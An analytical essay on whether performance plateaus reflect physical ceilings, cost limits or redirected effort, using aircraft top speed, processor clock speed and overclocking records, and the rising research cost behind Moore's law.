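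Air that meets the nose of an aircraft slows almost to a stop relative to it, and the compression heats the air. The temperature of air that has stopped completely is the stagnation temperature:

$$T_0 = T\,(1 + 0.2M^2)$$

Here *T* is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin, *M* is the Mach number, and 0.2 is a constant for air at moderate temperatures. The lower stratosphere is at about 217 K, or −56.5 °C.

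| Mach number | 1 + 0.2*M*² | Stagnation temperature (K) | Stagnation temperature (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 1.14 | 248 | −25 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 390 | 117 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 607 | 333 |

An airliner's nose therefore stays below freezing, while the nose of an aircraft flying at Mach 2 is hotter than boiling water. Most of the skin is somewhat cooler than the stagnation temperature, because air flowing along it doesn't stop completely and the surface radiates heat away. But on a long flight, the whole structure gradually warms up. Ordinary aircraft aluminium weakens with long exposure to temperatures much above 120 °C, so Concorde's designers, who used aluminium, stopped near Mach 2. Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly of titanium, which was expensive and difficult to machine, and the Soviet designers of the MiG-25 used mostly steel, which is heavy.

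Stagnation temperature rises with the square of speed, without a sudden jump, so going from Mach 1 to Mach 2 adds 130 °C and going from Mach 2 to Mach 3 adds 217 °C. Each material has a performance ceiling, but engineers can get past it by switching to a more expensive material, so heat is mainly a cost limit for the aircraft as a whole. The F-X design that Boyd rejected would have faced a stagnation temperature of about 259 °C at Mach 2.7, so rejecting it also avoided the cost of withstanding that heat.

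Engines have a similar problem, because they take in the heated air. The SR-71's crews had to keep the air entering the compressor below 427 °C. By the formula, stratospheric air reaches that temperature at Mach 3.34, almost exactly the speed of the 1976 record. The SR-71 was therefore close to a true performance ceiling, at least for its own engines. Nobody has broken the record in the fifty years since. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the limits of turbojets and how much to the lack of a buyer for a faster aircraft.

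### Fuel, missiles and stealth

A fighter usually needs its afterburner, which sprays extra fuel into the exhaust, to reach top speed. Stillion reports that, at sea level, the afterburner on the engine that powers most F-16s raises thrust from 17,000 to 29,000 pounds and fuel consumption from 12,000 to 55,000 pounds an hour, so 70% more thrust takes about four and a half times as much fuel. An F-16 carries roughly 7,000 pounds of fuel internally, which would last less than eight minutes at that rate.

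A few aircraft, such as the F-22, can fly supersonically without an afterburner, but doing so also shortens their range. In Stillion's example, an aircraft can fight 800 nautical miles from its base if it cruises at Mach 0.8, but only 600 if it cruises at Mach 1.8. A fighter engine burns about three to four times as much fuel per hour near full power as it does when cruising. Mach 1.8 is 2.25 times as fast as Mach 0.8, so an aircraft burning three times as much fuel per hour uses a third more per mile, which reduces the radius from 800 nautical miles to Stillion's 600. At four times the fuel per hour, the radius would be only 450.

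Surface-to-air missiles first encouraged the pursuit of speed and then undermined it. *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report by the Air Force's scientific advisers, predicted that only aircraft or missiles moving at extreme speed would get through such defences. But in 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane at about 70,000 feet, and American bomber crews began training to fly in under the enemy's radar, where the thick air makes Mach 2 impractical. Speed and great height still protected the SR-71, which no enemy missile ever shot down, but only a small, expensive fleet could operate that way.

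Stealth was another way to get past the defences, and designing for it sometimes reduced an aircraft's top speed. The B-1A bomber of 1974 reached about Mach 2.2 with engine inlets that adjusted to its speed. For the B-1B, which entered service in 1986, Rockwell used simpler fixed inlets that reflected less radar, and top speed fell to about Mach 1.25. Rockwell had already built the faster version, so the drop reflects a trade of speed for stealth rather than a limit of bomber technology.

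Heat also makes a fast aircraft easier to find. Stillion calculated how far away an infrared sensor would detect an aircraft at different speeds, and how much warning the sensor's crew would get, using Mach 0.8 as the baseline.

| Speed of the approaching aircraft | Detection range | Warning time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mach 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mach 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Mach 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Mach 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
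| Mach 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.3 |

Most of the penalty comes at Mach 1, when a cone of hot, compressed air forms around the aircraft. Past that point, more speed shortens the warning again, but even at Mach 2.2 the defenders get 30% more warning than from a subsonic attacker. In this calculation, the best speed for a pilot who relies on surprise is just below the speed of sound.

### How rarely pilots used top speed

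Speed was a great advantage when pilots had to see their opponents. In another of Stillion's examples, the target of a typical Second World War fighter attacking from behind could see it for about 35 seconds before it came within gun range, compared with only 21 seconds for the faster Me 262 jet. By 1991 American pilots were getting their first warnings by radio from radar aircraft, which usually detected the enemy about 70 nautical miles away.

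Stillion reviewed records of the 33 Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft that coalition pilots shot down around the 1991 Gulf War. No American aircraft exceeded 650 knots in these fights, about Mach 1.03 at the altitude flown, even when chasing targets at 700 knots or more. Nearly all the aircraft involved could fly much faster. In one fight, two MiG-21s approached four American F/A-18s head-on at supersonic speed. The Americans were warned at 15 nautical miles, 45 seconds before the groups would have met, and destroyed both MiGs within 20 seconds.

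One war is limited evidence, especially since the coalition had radar aircraft overhead and far more fighters than Iraq. Speed also lets an aircraft fire missiles farther and leave a fight more easily. But few pilots were asking for more than Mach 2, so satisfied demand explains part of the plateau.

### What improved instead

If air forces moved their effort to other qualities, those qualities should have improved while top speed stayed flat. Rate of climb, for example, did improve. In 1962 a Phantom took 371 seconds to reach 30,000 metres from a standing start, and in February 1975 a specially modified F-15 took 208 seconds, according to This Day in Aviation. Spending also shifted. By Hallion's figures, electronics rose from 6% of a fighter's cost in 1945 to over 20% by 1990, while the airframe's share fell from about 66% to 47%. The F-15A had 60,000 lines of software, and the later F-15E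 had 2.4 million. Stem (2018), in *Estimating Future Air Dominance*, lists stealth as the main aim of the generation developed from the 1970s to the 1990s, followed by cheaper stealth, the merging of sensor data, communications and endurance.

Such lists don't show whether fighters as a whole kept improving as fast as before. Stanley and Miller (1979) tried to measure this for the Air Force in *Measuring technological change in jet fighter aircraft*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND's *Performance advances in fighter aircraft* describes an approach that tracks several performance qualities at once, because designers have to trade them off against each other.

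A later exercise of the same kind gives usable numbers. Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006), in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, took 19 American fighters that first flew before 1960 and fitted an equation that predicts the year of first flight from four qualities:

$$\text{year} = 1937.4 + 6.89\,M + 4.03\,H + 0.0027\,P + 0.34\,R$$

*M* is the aircraft's top Mach number, *H* is its average flying hours between failures, *P* is its payload in pounds, and *R* is the range in miles of the missiles it can fire at targets beyond sight. An increase of 1 in the top Mach number counts as about seven years of progress, and an extra hour between failures counts as about four. The next table shows the equation's results for seven later fighters.

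| Fighter | Actual first flight | Year the equation predicts | Years behind the old trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-4E | 1967 | 1959 | 8 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1963 | 8 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1976 | −5 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1968 | 4 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1968 | 6 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1972 | 6 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1975 | 7 |

Six of the seven fighters flew later than the old trend predicts for aircraft with their qualities, but the delay doesn't grow, whereas a continuing slowdown would make it grow. From the F-4E to the F-20, the predicted date advances by 16 years and the actual date by 15. The F-20 was no faster than the F-4E, so the other three qualities together must account for the whole predicted advance. Much of the F-4E's delay arises because it was a late version of an aircraft that first flew in 1958.

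Seven aircraft are too few to prove much, and the model's four qualities leave out others that matter. As Inman and colleagues point out, the F-5E looks five years ahead of its time only because the equation ignores its very short range. The model also leaves out stealth, which would make progress in fighters since the 1980s look slower than it was. Alexander and Mitchell had the same problem with milling machines, airliners and turbine engines in another RAND study, *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products* (1984), and concluded that omitted qualities make such measures unreliable.

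Buyers did not lack money either. In *Technological change in U.S. jet fighter aircraft*, Bongers and Torres (2014) describe a sharp rise in the cost of each new generation. Air forces were willing to pay much more for a fighter, and they chose to spend the increase on things other than speed. The US Air Force is making the same choice with its planned F-47. According to its published figures, the F-47 will have a top speed above Mach 2, about the same as the F-22, but a combat radius of more than 1,000 nautical miles, compared with 590. McCabe is less optimistic, writing in *Air & Space Power Journal* that the technology of crewed tactical aircraft may be reaching a period of little change. If so, the plateau in speed was an early part of a wider slowdown, though the gains in electronics and stealth make that hard to accept for the decades before 2010.

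### Why continuing counts for more than stopping

An air force does not have to keep ticket prices down, but it has aims other than speed. If its aircraft keep getting faster, more speed was available, which is strong evidence against a ceiling. If they stop getting faster, that is only weak evidence for a ceiling, because the air force may instead prefer stealth.

A small calculation shows how weak. Let *c* be the probability, before looking at the actor, that a ceiling exists at a certain speed, and let *s* be the probability that the actor would have stopped there even without a ceiling. If the actor does stop, the probability of a ceiling becomes

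$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)\,s}$$

Suppose the initial probability of a ceiling, *c*, is 50%, and let *s* be the probability that a buyer would stop even without one. For a buyer with many other aims, *s* might be 80%, and seeing it stop raises the probability of a ceiling only to 56%. For a well-funded buyer that cares only about speed, *s* might be 10%, and the probability rises to 91%. If either buyer instead goes past that speed, the probability of a ceiling there falls to zero, provided the measurement is right and the technology is the same.

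For fighters, *s* was clearly high. Air Force officers wrote down their reasons for wanting other qualities, and their pilots rarely used the speed they already had. So the long plateau near Mach 2 is almost no evidence of how fast a fighter could fly. The SR-71 is more informative because its designers wanted as much speed as they could get. The temperature limit on its engines suggests a real ceiling for that design.

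The proviso about technology matters just as much. The X-15 reached Mach 6.7, which disproves any lower ceiling on the speed of crewed flight, but it was powered by a rocket, so its record doesn't show how fast a turbojet can go.

### The hypersonic flights of the 2020s

Hypersonic flight means flight at Mach 5 or more, where the formula gives a stagnation temperature of over 1,000 °C. Stratolaunch, an American company, flew its uncrewed Talon-A2 above Mach 5 in December 2024 and again in March 2025, and recovered it on a runway both times. The US Army and Navy also successfully tested a hypersonic missile in December 2024. The Pentagon paid for the Talon flights to test components for hypersonic weapons, so the military is funding extreme speed again.

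These flights change little for crewed aircraft. A pilot had already gone faster in 1967, and Talon-A2, like the X-15, rides up on a larger aircraft and then accelerates with a rocket. The flights show that engineers can recover a hypersonic vehicle and fly it again within a few months, but not that a jet engine can take off from a runway and reach Mach 5, or that a cabin can stay cool for hours at that speed. NASA's X-43A came closer to demonstrating such a jet engine in 2004, when it reached 6,755 mph with a scramjet, which burns fuel in air moving faster than sound. But it was also uncrewed, needed a rocket to get up to speed, and ran its engine for only about ten seconds.

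The military has less need for a very fast crewed aircraft than it had in the 1960s. A missile can deliver a warhead at Mach 5 without carrying a pilot or returning, and satellites now take many of the pictures the SR-71 used to take. Hermeus, a start-up, wants to beat the SR-71's record with a jet, but its aircraft are uncrewed, and the first one to fly, in May 2025, stayed well below the speed of sound.

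## Whether unconstrained actors kept going: processor clock speed and overclocking

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps, or cycles, it runs each second, measured in megahertz (MHz, millions) or gigahertz (GHz, billions). Intel's 8088 chip ran at 5 MHz in 1979. The Pentium III reached 1 GHz in March 2000 (Intel, 2000), and the Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in November 2004, so clock speed had grown by about 30% a year for 25 years. Growth then slowed to 2.6% a year, and in March 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip had a maximum speed of 6.2 GHz.

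Most chipmakers have to sell processors that a fan or a small radiator can cool. Overclockers, who run chips above their factory speed for sport, don't have this constraint. Some cool a processor with liquid helium to hold a record frequency for a few seconds. IBM's mainframe customers are in between, because they need a machine that runs all day but will pay for elaborate cooling.

### Dennard scaling and how it ended

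A transistor is an electrical switch, and each time a chip switches one, it charges or discharges a tiny capacitance, *C*. Charging it to a voltage *V* takes an amount of energy equal to *CV*² from the power supply. Half of this becomes heat during charging and the other half during discharging. If the cycle repeats *f* times a second, the power is

$$P = C V^2 f$$

For a whole chip, engineers also multiply by the fraction of transistors that switch in a typical cycle.

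In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The table shows the effect of reducing both by 30%, and what changes if the voltage stays the same.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by 30% too | Voltage stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacitance of a transistor | × 0.70 | × 0.70 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.49 | × 1.00 |
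| Clock speed | × 1.43 | × 1.43 |
| Power of a transistor | × 0.49 | × 1.00 |
| Area of a transistor | × 0.49 | × 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1.00 | × 2.04 |

Under Dennard scaling, a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors and run them 43% faster without giving off more heat, because voltage fell as transistors shrank. If voltage doesn't fall, the same increases in transistor count and speed double the heat from each square millimetre.

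Supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate, or control terminal, passes a threshold, but a little current flows even below that threshold. At room temperature, the threshold must rise by 60 millivolts to cut this leakage tenfold in an ideal transistor, and by more in a real one. That minimum depends on temperature, not size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't lower it. If designers keep the threshold fixed to limit leakage and lower only the supply voltage, the transistors become slow. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reported that supply voltage had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation of chips (about 2001). *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (Shape of Code, 2026) adds that the insulating layer under the gate also leaked badly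 once it was less than seven atoms thick.

Horowitz and colleagues found that clock speeds had roughly doubled with each generation, much faster than transistor speeds had risen. The rest of the gain came from design, especially deeper pipelines, which divide the work on each instruction into more and shorter stages and so allow a faster clock. Power per unit of area rose about thirtyfold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, so chips were already running hot by then. Part of the rise in clock speed had therefore come from using up the room for extra heat, which could happen only once.

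### Intel's plan for 10 GHz

*Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000) reported that in December 2000 Intel expected to build 10 GHz processors within five to ten years, with more than 400 million transistors and running on less than one volt. The Pentium 4 then ran at 1.5 GHz on 1.7 volts. A year later, Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001) described a new gate insulator that reduced leakage by a factor of 10,000.

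Intel's engineers knew about the obstacles. A company press release of November 2001 called power and heat limiting factors, and Dennard's 1974 paper had mentioned leakage as a limit on scaling, as *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points out. The engineers were unsure whether someone would find a way around the leakage in time. The new kind of insulator reached Intel's products in 2007, but the voltage never fell far enough below one volt to make 10 GHz practical.

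The next Pentium 4, code-named Tejas, was due in 2005. Intel cancelled it in May 2004 and brought its first dual-core chips (two processors on one piece of silicon) forward by 12 to 18 months. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power consumption and to trouble manufacturing high-frequency chips. Neowin's *Intel to introduce dual core microprocessors in 2005* reported that an Intel spokesman denied any problem with Tejas and said dual-core chips would serve customers better.

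These accounts describe both a cost limit and redirected effort. The evidence for redirected effort is good, because another Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that the Tejas engineers had moved to dual-core projects. But later in 2004 Intel also cancelled a 4 GHz version of the existing Pentium 4, as Gruener reported in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. That version would have been only 5% faster than the 3.8 GHz model and would have needed no new design. Intel had sold chips by their clock speed for 25 years, so it probably gave up this small step because it was unusually expensive.

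### What another gigahertz costs

The power formula shows why. A transistor switches faster at a higher voltage, so suppose that voltage has to rise in step with frequency. Going from 4 to 5 GHz multiplies both by 1.25, and the power becomes

$$1.25^2 \times 1.25 = 1.25^3 \approx 1.95$$

times as high. A chip that used 100 watts at 4 GHz would use 195 watts at 5 GHz, which is 95% more power for 25% more speed. By the same rule, 10 GHz would take nearly 16 times the power of 4 GHz.

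Real chips don't follow the cube rule exactly, but one from AMD, Intel's main rival, came close. AMD's FX-8350 of 2012 ran at 4.0 GHz with a power rating of 125 watts. In 2013 AMD released the FX-9590, which ran the same design at 4.7 GHz. The cube rule predicts 203 watts for that speed, and AMD rated the chip at 220. The FX-9590 first sold for roughly $900, compared with $199 for the FX-8350, and its price fell by more than half within months. Few buyers wanted the extra speed given the high price and the heat.

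More cores were a better use of the same power. The next table applies the cube rule to four designs.

| Design | Power | Work per second, if the task divides perfectly | Work per second, if the task can't be divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One core at 4 GHz | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One core at 5 GHz | 1.95 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Two cores at 4 GHz | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Two cores at 3.2 GHz | 1.02 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

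Doubling the power to make a core faster yields a quarter more work, while using that power to run a second core yields up to twice the original work. Two slower cores can do 60% more work than one fast core on almost the same power. Horowitz and colleagues recommended parallel designs for this reason, but warned that they depend on programs with enough work to keep every unit busy. Much of the software of 2004 used only one core, so many users initially gained little from the extra cores.

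Designers could also get more work from each cycle. The Pentium 4's pipeline was very deep (31 stages in the 2004 version), and a deep pipeline wastes a lot of work whenever the processor wrongly guesses which instruction comes next. De Maesschalck (2004) noted in *Intel Tejas and Jayhawk dropped, Pentium M is more interesting* that Intel's Pentium M, a laptop chip with a shorter pipeline and a much slower clock, performed nearly as well on considerably less power. The Pentium M's successors replaced the Pentium 4 on the desktop in 2006.

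### The overclocking record

To set a frequency record, an overclocker needs only one core to reach the target speed long enough for a program called CPU-Z to record it. The chip doesn't have to do useful work. Competitors switch off cores they don't need and often run Windows 7, which has fewer background tasks than later versions. HWBOT (2025), the site that keeps the rankings, sets no rules on hardware for the world record, so competitors can use even unreleased chips.

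Competitive overclockers put great effort into setting records. In *Raptor Lake's Unbreakable Overclocking World Record*, Plaisier describes how his team set the March 2024 record. They spent weeks sorting through processors and chose one that ran about 100 MHz faster than the next best of the thousands that overclockers had tested. A record attempt usually takes 100 to 250 litres of liquid helium, which boils at 4 degrees above absolute zero, compared with 77 degrees for the more common liquid nitrogen.

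| Date | Speed (MHz) | Processor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2012 | 8,794 | AMD FX-8350 |
| October 2022 | 8,813 | Intel Core i9-13900K |
| December 2022 | 9,009 | Intel Core i9-13900K |
| October 2023 | 9,044 | Intel Core i9-14900KF |
| March 2024 | 9,118 | Intel Core i9-14900KS |
| January 2025 (disputed) | 9,122 | Intel Core i9-14900KF |
| August 2025 (disputed) | 9,130 | Intel Core i9-14900KF |
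| May 2026 | 9,206 | Intel Core i9-14900KF |

Both disputed results belong to the Chinese overclocker wytiwx, who also set the 2026 record. HWBOT announced the January one as a world record in *New CPU Freq WR by Wytiwx on Liquid Helium* (2025) and later ranked the August one first. But *New CPU WR, now set at 9206.34 MHz by wytiwx (CN)*, HWBOT's report of the 2026 record, names the March 2024 result as the one he beat. Hofer (2026), in *9206 MHz*, could no longer find the August entry on the site and suspected that HWBOT had declared it invalid. (He gives its speed as 9,133 MHz, apparently a slip, since his August 2025 article has 9,130.33 MHz.) TweakTown's *Intel Core i9-14900KF breaches 9.2 GHz* still counts both results as records. HWBOT has given no public reason for the change, so it is safest to leave both out. Doing so makes little difference, because both are within 13 MHz of the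 2024 record.

The older part of the series has a similar problem. Some accounts put the record before October 2022 at 8,723 MHz, which an AMD FX-8370 reached in 2014. Both AMD chips use the same 2012 design, Piledriver, which therefore held the record for about ten years on either account.

| Series | Period | Total gain (MHz) | Gain per year (MHz) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory peak, Intel | March 2000 to November 2004 | 2,800 | 600 |
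| Factory peak, Intel | November 2004 to March 2024 | 2,400 | 124 |
| Overclocking record | November 2012 to October 2022 | 19 | 2 |
| Overclocking record | December 2022 to May 2026 | 198 | 58 |
| Overclocking record | November 2012 to May 2026 | 412 | 31 |

The record rose by 196 MHz, or 2%, in the eight weeks between October and December 2022, when Plaisier's team removed most of the remaining heat by moving from liquid nitrogen to helium. Over the whole period from 2012, the record rose by about 31 MHz, or 0.3%, a year. At that rate, overclockers would reach 10 GHz in about 2052.

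These results rule out a performance ceiling at 3.8 GHz. Overclockers first reached 8 GHz in 2007, according to Tom's Hardware's *Raptor Lake 9.1 GHz overclockers share secrets*, when Intel's highest-clocked desktop chip was still the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4. The factory peak has since risen faster than the record, which was more than twice as high in 2007 but only about one and a half times as high in March 2024.

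The slow progress above 8 GHz suggests that a ceiling is near. Cooling with helium nearly eliminates leakage and lets the metal wires conduct better, so heat is no longer the main obstacle. The remaining obstacle is time, because a signal has to pass through every transistor in the longest pipeline stage within one cycle, which lasts 109 trillionths of a second at 9.2 GHz.

### Overclockers can't redesign the chip

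Chip designers decide how much work has to happen in each clock cycle. If they divide the work into shorter stages, the clock can run faster, even if the chip does no more useful work per second. They could also choose lower threshold voltages for a chip meant to run only at very low temperatures. Overclockers can do neither. They have to pick the best of the chips that Intel and AMD sell, whereas Cold War air forces could order aircraft designed for their needs instead of modifying airliners.

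The best results for different designs show how much this matters.

| Year | Maker and design | Highest overclock (MHz) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | Intel Cedar Mill (late Pentium 4 family) | 8,544 |
| 2012 | AMD Piledriver | 8,794 |
| 2015 | AMD Excavator | 4,903 |
| 2015 | Intel Skylake | 7,056 |
| 2017 | AMD Zen | 5,905 |
| 2021 | Intel Alder Lake | 7,800 |
| 2022 | AMD Zen 4 | 7,471 |
| 2022 | Intel Raptor Lake | 9,206 |
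| 2024 | Intel Arrow Lake | 7,489 |

AMD's best result fell by 44% in three years, much as the record for gasoline cars fell after 1990. A physical ceiling can't explain such a fall. AMD had laid out Excavator mainly for laptops. It then designed Zen to do more work per cycle, and Zen chips were much better than Piledriver chips despite their lower clock speed records. Piledriver was slower than Intel's chips at everyday computing even when it was current.

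The most informative entry is Cedar Mill, part of the Pentium 4 family, which Intel designed for clock speed above all. A cheap Celeron version from 2006 reached 8,544 MHz when cooled with liquid nitrogen. The 2026 record is only 8% higher, even though it used a chip from a much later manufacturing process and a colder liquid. Tom's Hardware's *Oldies Goldies* counted 117 processors that had passed 8 GHz by about 2020, and the vast majority were AMD FX chips or members of the Cedar Mill family. Better manufacturing has raised the record very little since makers stopped designing for clock speed.

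More recently, Intel designed Arrow Lake for efficiency. Its clock speed record on liquid helium is 7,488.8 MHz, according to TechSpot, which is 19% below that of the older Raptor Lake. TweakTown suggests that the newest manufacturing processes may also not reach frequencies as high as the mature process used for Raptor Lake. If so, part of the decline has a technical cause, though manufacturers may have chosen to tune the newer processes for density and low power.

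A chip may also have a low record only because it fails in extreme cold. Plaisier says each additional component on the chip, such as a memory controller, makes failure more likely, so he expects future processors to struggle. The record therefore depends on a chip's tolerance of cold as well as its speed.

All this weakens the case for a ceiling near 9 GHz. In the formula applied earlier to air forces, *s* was the probability that an actor would stop even without a ceiling. For overclockers it might be 60%, because they would stall whenever chipmakers lost interest in clock speed. Starting from even odds, their near-halt then raises the probability of a ceiling only to 63%. (Contestants who race to train small language models quickly can change the design itself, so their results are more informative.)

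### IBM's mainframes

IBM designs its own chips for its mainframes, which banks and insurers use to process transactions. These customers will pay for water cooling and machines the size of a wardrobe. The z10 of 2008 ran at 4.4 GHz, the z196 of 2010 at 5.2 GHz and the zEC12 of 2012 at 5.5 GHz. Intel's fastest desktop chips peaked at about 4 GHz in 2012. IBM's figures are sustained speeds for every core, while a desktop chip usually reaches its peak speed on only one or two cores for short periods.

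A maker less concerned about heat could therefore build and sell a processor nearly 50% faster in clock speed than the old Pentium 4, eight years after Intel gave up on 4 GHz. This is strong evidence that cost limited the clock speed of ordinary desktop chips. But IBM's clock speeds then stopped rising too. The z13 of 2015 ran at only 5.0 GHz, and the z17 of 2025 returned to the 2012 speed of 5.5 GHz.

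IBM's customers care about completed transactions, not clock speed, so this plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling. The z13 had eight cores per chip instead of six, and IBM rated each core as about 10% faster despite the slower clock. IBM made the same tradeoff Intel had made in 2004, even though IBM's customers could tolerate much more heat than Intel's.

### Which cause explains the plateau

Clock speeds stalled in 2004 mainly because voltage had stopped falling, so each further increase in speed took a disproportionate amount of power. Intel gave up even the small step to 4 GHz. In response, engineers shifted their effort to adding cores and doing more work per cycle, which had become better ways to gain performance for the power used.

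The highest factory clock speeds of the next two decades show that the limit set by power use could move. By the cube rule, a Pentium 4 that used 115 watts at 3.8 GHz would have needed about 500 watts at 6.2 GHz. Intel's Core i9-14900KS reaches 6.2 GHz with an official rating of 253 watts for all 24 cores, although PC Perspective's *Intel Announces the 6.2 GHz Core i9-14900KS Processor* (2024) predicted that it would draw an unusual amount of power. Smaller transistors and better insulators reduced the power needed to run at a given speed.

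Even so, 6 GHz was barely sustainable. In 2024 Intel traced failures in many of its Raptor Lake chips to excessive voltage and extended their warranty by two years. Arrow Lake, its next desktop design, peaks at 5.7 GHz. AMD's desktop chips have also stayed at 5.7 GHz since 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*. The article's only evidence that the next generation will exceed that speed is a leaker's claim.

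Redirected effort explains much of what happened after 2004, because processors kept improving in other ways. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019) found, in three decades of microprocessor data, that value to users rose steadily even as shrinking slowed, helped by new materials and better design. But the speed of a single sequence of instructions, which depends on both clock speed and work per cycle, has risen much more slowly since 2004 than it did before. If engineers had stopped pursuing clock speed only because other work was equally productive, single-sequence speed should have kept rising at its old pace. For programs that can't use many cores, the newer work improved performance less than the earlier work had.

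The evidence supports a ceiling at 9 GHz for existing chips, at any price an overclocker will pay. It is unknown whether silicon processors in general have a ceiling there. To find out, someone would have to design a processor for clock speed alone, with very short pipeline stages and transistors made for extreme cold, and no chipmaker has had a commercial reason to do that.

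## How the cost of each further improvement behaved

Many technologies have no unconstrained actor to learn from, so the second test uses what ordinary producers paid for each further improvement as the plateau approached. This cost stays steady when effort is redirected and climbs ever more steeply near a ceiling or a cost limit. In many cases, though, it rises by about the same percentage with every step, a pattern that is easy to misread.

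### Two ways for costs to rise

Take two invented technologies that both start at 0 points, and let *E* be the total engineer-years spent on each so far. In the first, performance *q* grows with the logarithm of effort:

$$q = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{E}{100}\right)$$

In the second, performance saturates, which means that it approaches a ceiling, here 6 points:

$$q = \frac{6E}{E + 500}$$

The table shows what each further point costs in engineer-years.

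| Point | Logarithmic: cost | Multiple of the previous cost | Saturating: cost | Multiple of the previous cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 2nd | 200 | 2 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 400 | 2 | 250 | 1.7 |
| 4th | 800 | 2 | 500 | 2 |
| 5th | 1,600 | 2 | 1,500 | 3 |
| 6th | 3,200 | 2 | no amount is enough | – |

Cost rises in both columns, so rising cost alone does not show a ceiling. From the second point to the fifth, each point costs more for the technology without a ceiling. The ratio of each point's cost to the previous point's does reveal the ceiling, because it keeps growing, from 1.5 to 3 and then without limit. In the logarithmic case, which has no ceiling, each point always costs twice as much as the last, and engineers can keep improving the technology as long as someone keeps doubling the budget.

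Engineers who measure errors or losses often find a power law instead:

$$\text{error} = A\,E^{-\alpha}$$

Here each equal percentage reduction in error, rather than each equal step, multiplies total effort by a constant. Halving the error multiplies total effort by 4 if α is 0.5, and by 1,024 if α is 0.1. Adding a floor to the formula gives a saturating shape. With α at 0.5 and a floor of 1%, halving the error from 9% to 4.5% multiplies total effort by 5.2, the next halving by 7.8 and the one after that by 100. A fourth halving is impossible because it would take the error below 1%.

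### Where the next dollar goes

Producers don't stop at a particular cost. They compare what the next dollar would bring in each of its possible uses, and spend it where this product is greatest:

$$\text{return on the next dollar} = \text{value of a unit of improvement} \times \text{units of improvement per dollar}$$

Suppose a printer maker has one engineering team, which costs $1 million a year. The headline metric is speed in pages per minute, but the team could also work on saving ink. Then a supplier releases a print head that halves the cost of saving ink.

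| Improvement | Cost | Value to the maker | Return per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One more page per minute | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | 1.50 |
| 1% less ink, with the old print head | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | 1.20 |
| 1% less ink, with the new print head | $0.5 million | $1.2 million | 2.40 |

The team works on speed with the old print head and switches to saving ink with the new one. Printing speed then stops rising, although another page per minute still costs $2 million and would still be profitable. Suppose that each further ink saving costs 10% more than the last. The first five savings cost about $3.05 million. The sixth would cost $0.81 million and return $1.49 per dollar, slightly less than work on speed would return, so the team goes back to speed after about three years.

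The same calculation distinguishes a cost limit from redirected effort. At a cost limit, nearly every producer would get back less than a dollar for each further dollar spent on the headline metric, so they would stop even if they had nothing else to work on. When effort has been redirected, that dollar would still return more than a dollar, but something else pays better. Redirection requires a shortage of some kind, since a printer maker who could hire a second team on the same terms would pursue both goals. Intel's position in 2004 was mixed, because adding cores had become attractive and raising the clock speed also required much more power than before.

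### Moore's law, a trend that continued at rising cost

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that the number of researchers needed to achieve this doubling had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s.

The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), explains how they measured it. They added up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they estimated the semiconductor share of spending from the share of patents that concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the "effective number of researchers", the number of skilled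 people the money could have hired. The OECD points out that this isn't a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials.

Their measure of success is research productivity:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{yearly growth in transistors per chip}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

Bloom and colleagues assumed that growth stayed at 35% a year, which corresponds to a doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so under that assumption research productivity necessarily fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. There were about 21 doublings in that period, and each took on average about 14% more research than the one before. This resembles the logarithmic column of the table, but with a much smaller multiple. Chipmakers kept the trend going throughout the period because they were willing to pay for the extra research, so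 an 18-fold rise in effort is not enough to show that a ceiling is near.

Whether further improvement became harder depends on the unit. Twenty-one doublings multiply the number of transistors on a chip by more than two million, while research effort rose only 18-fold. The research needed for each doubling therefore rose, but the research needed to add one more transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For diagnosing a plateau, the best unit is the one that buyers pay for. A computer maker in 2014 would have had no use for a chip with 2,000 more transistors, although Intel's first processor, in 1971, had only about that many in total.

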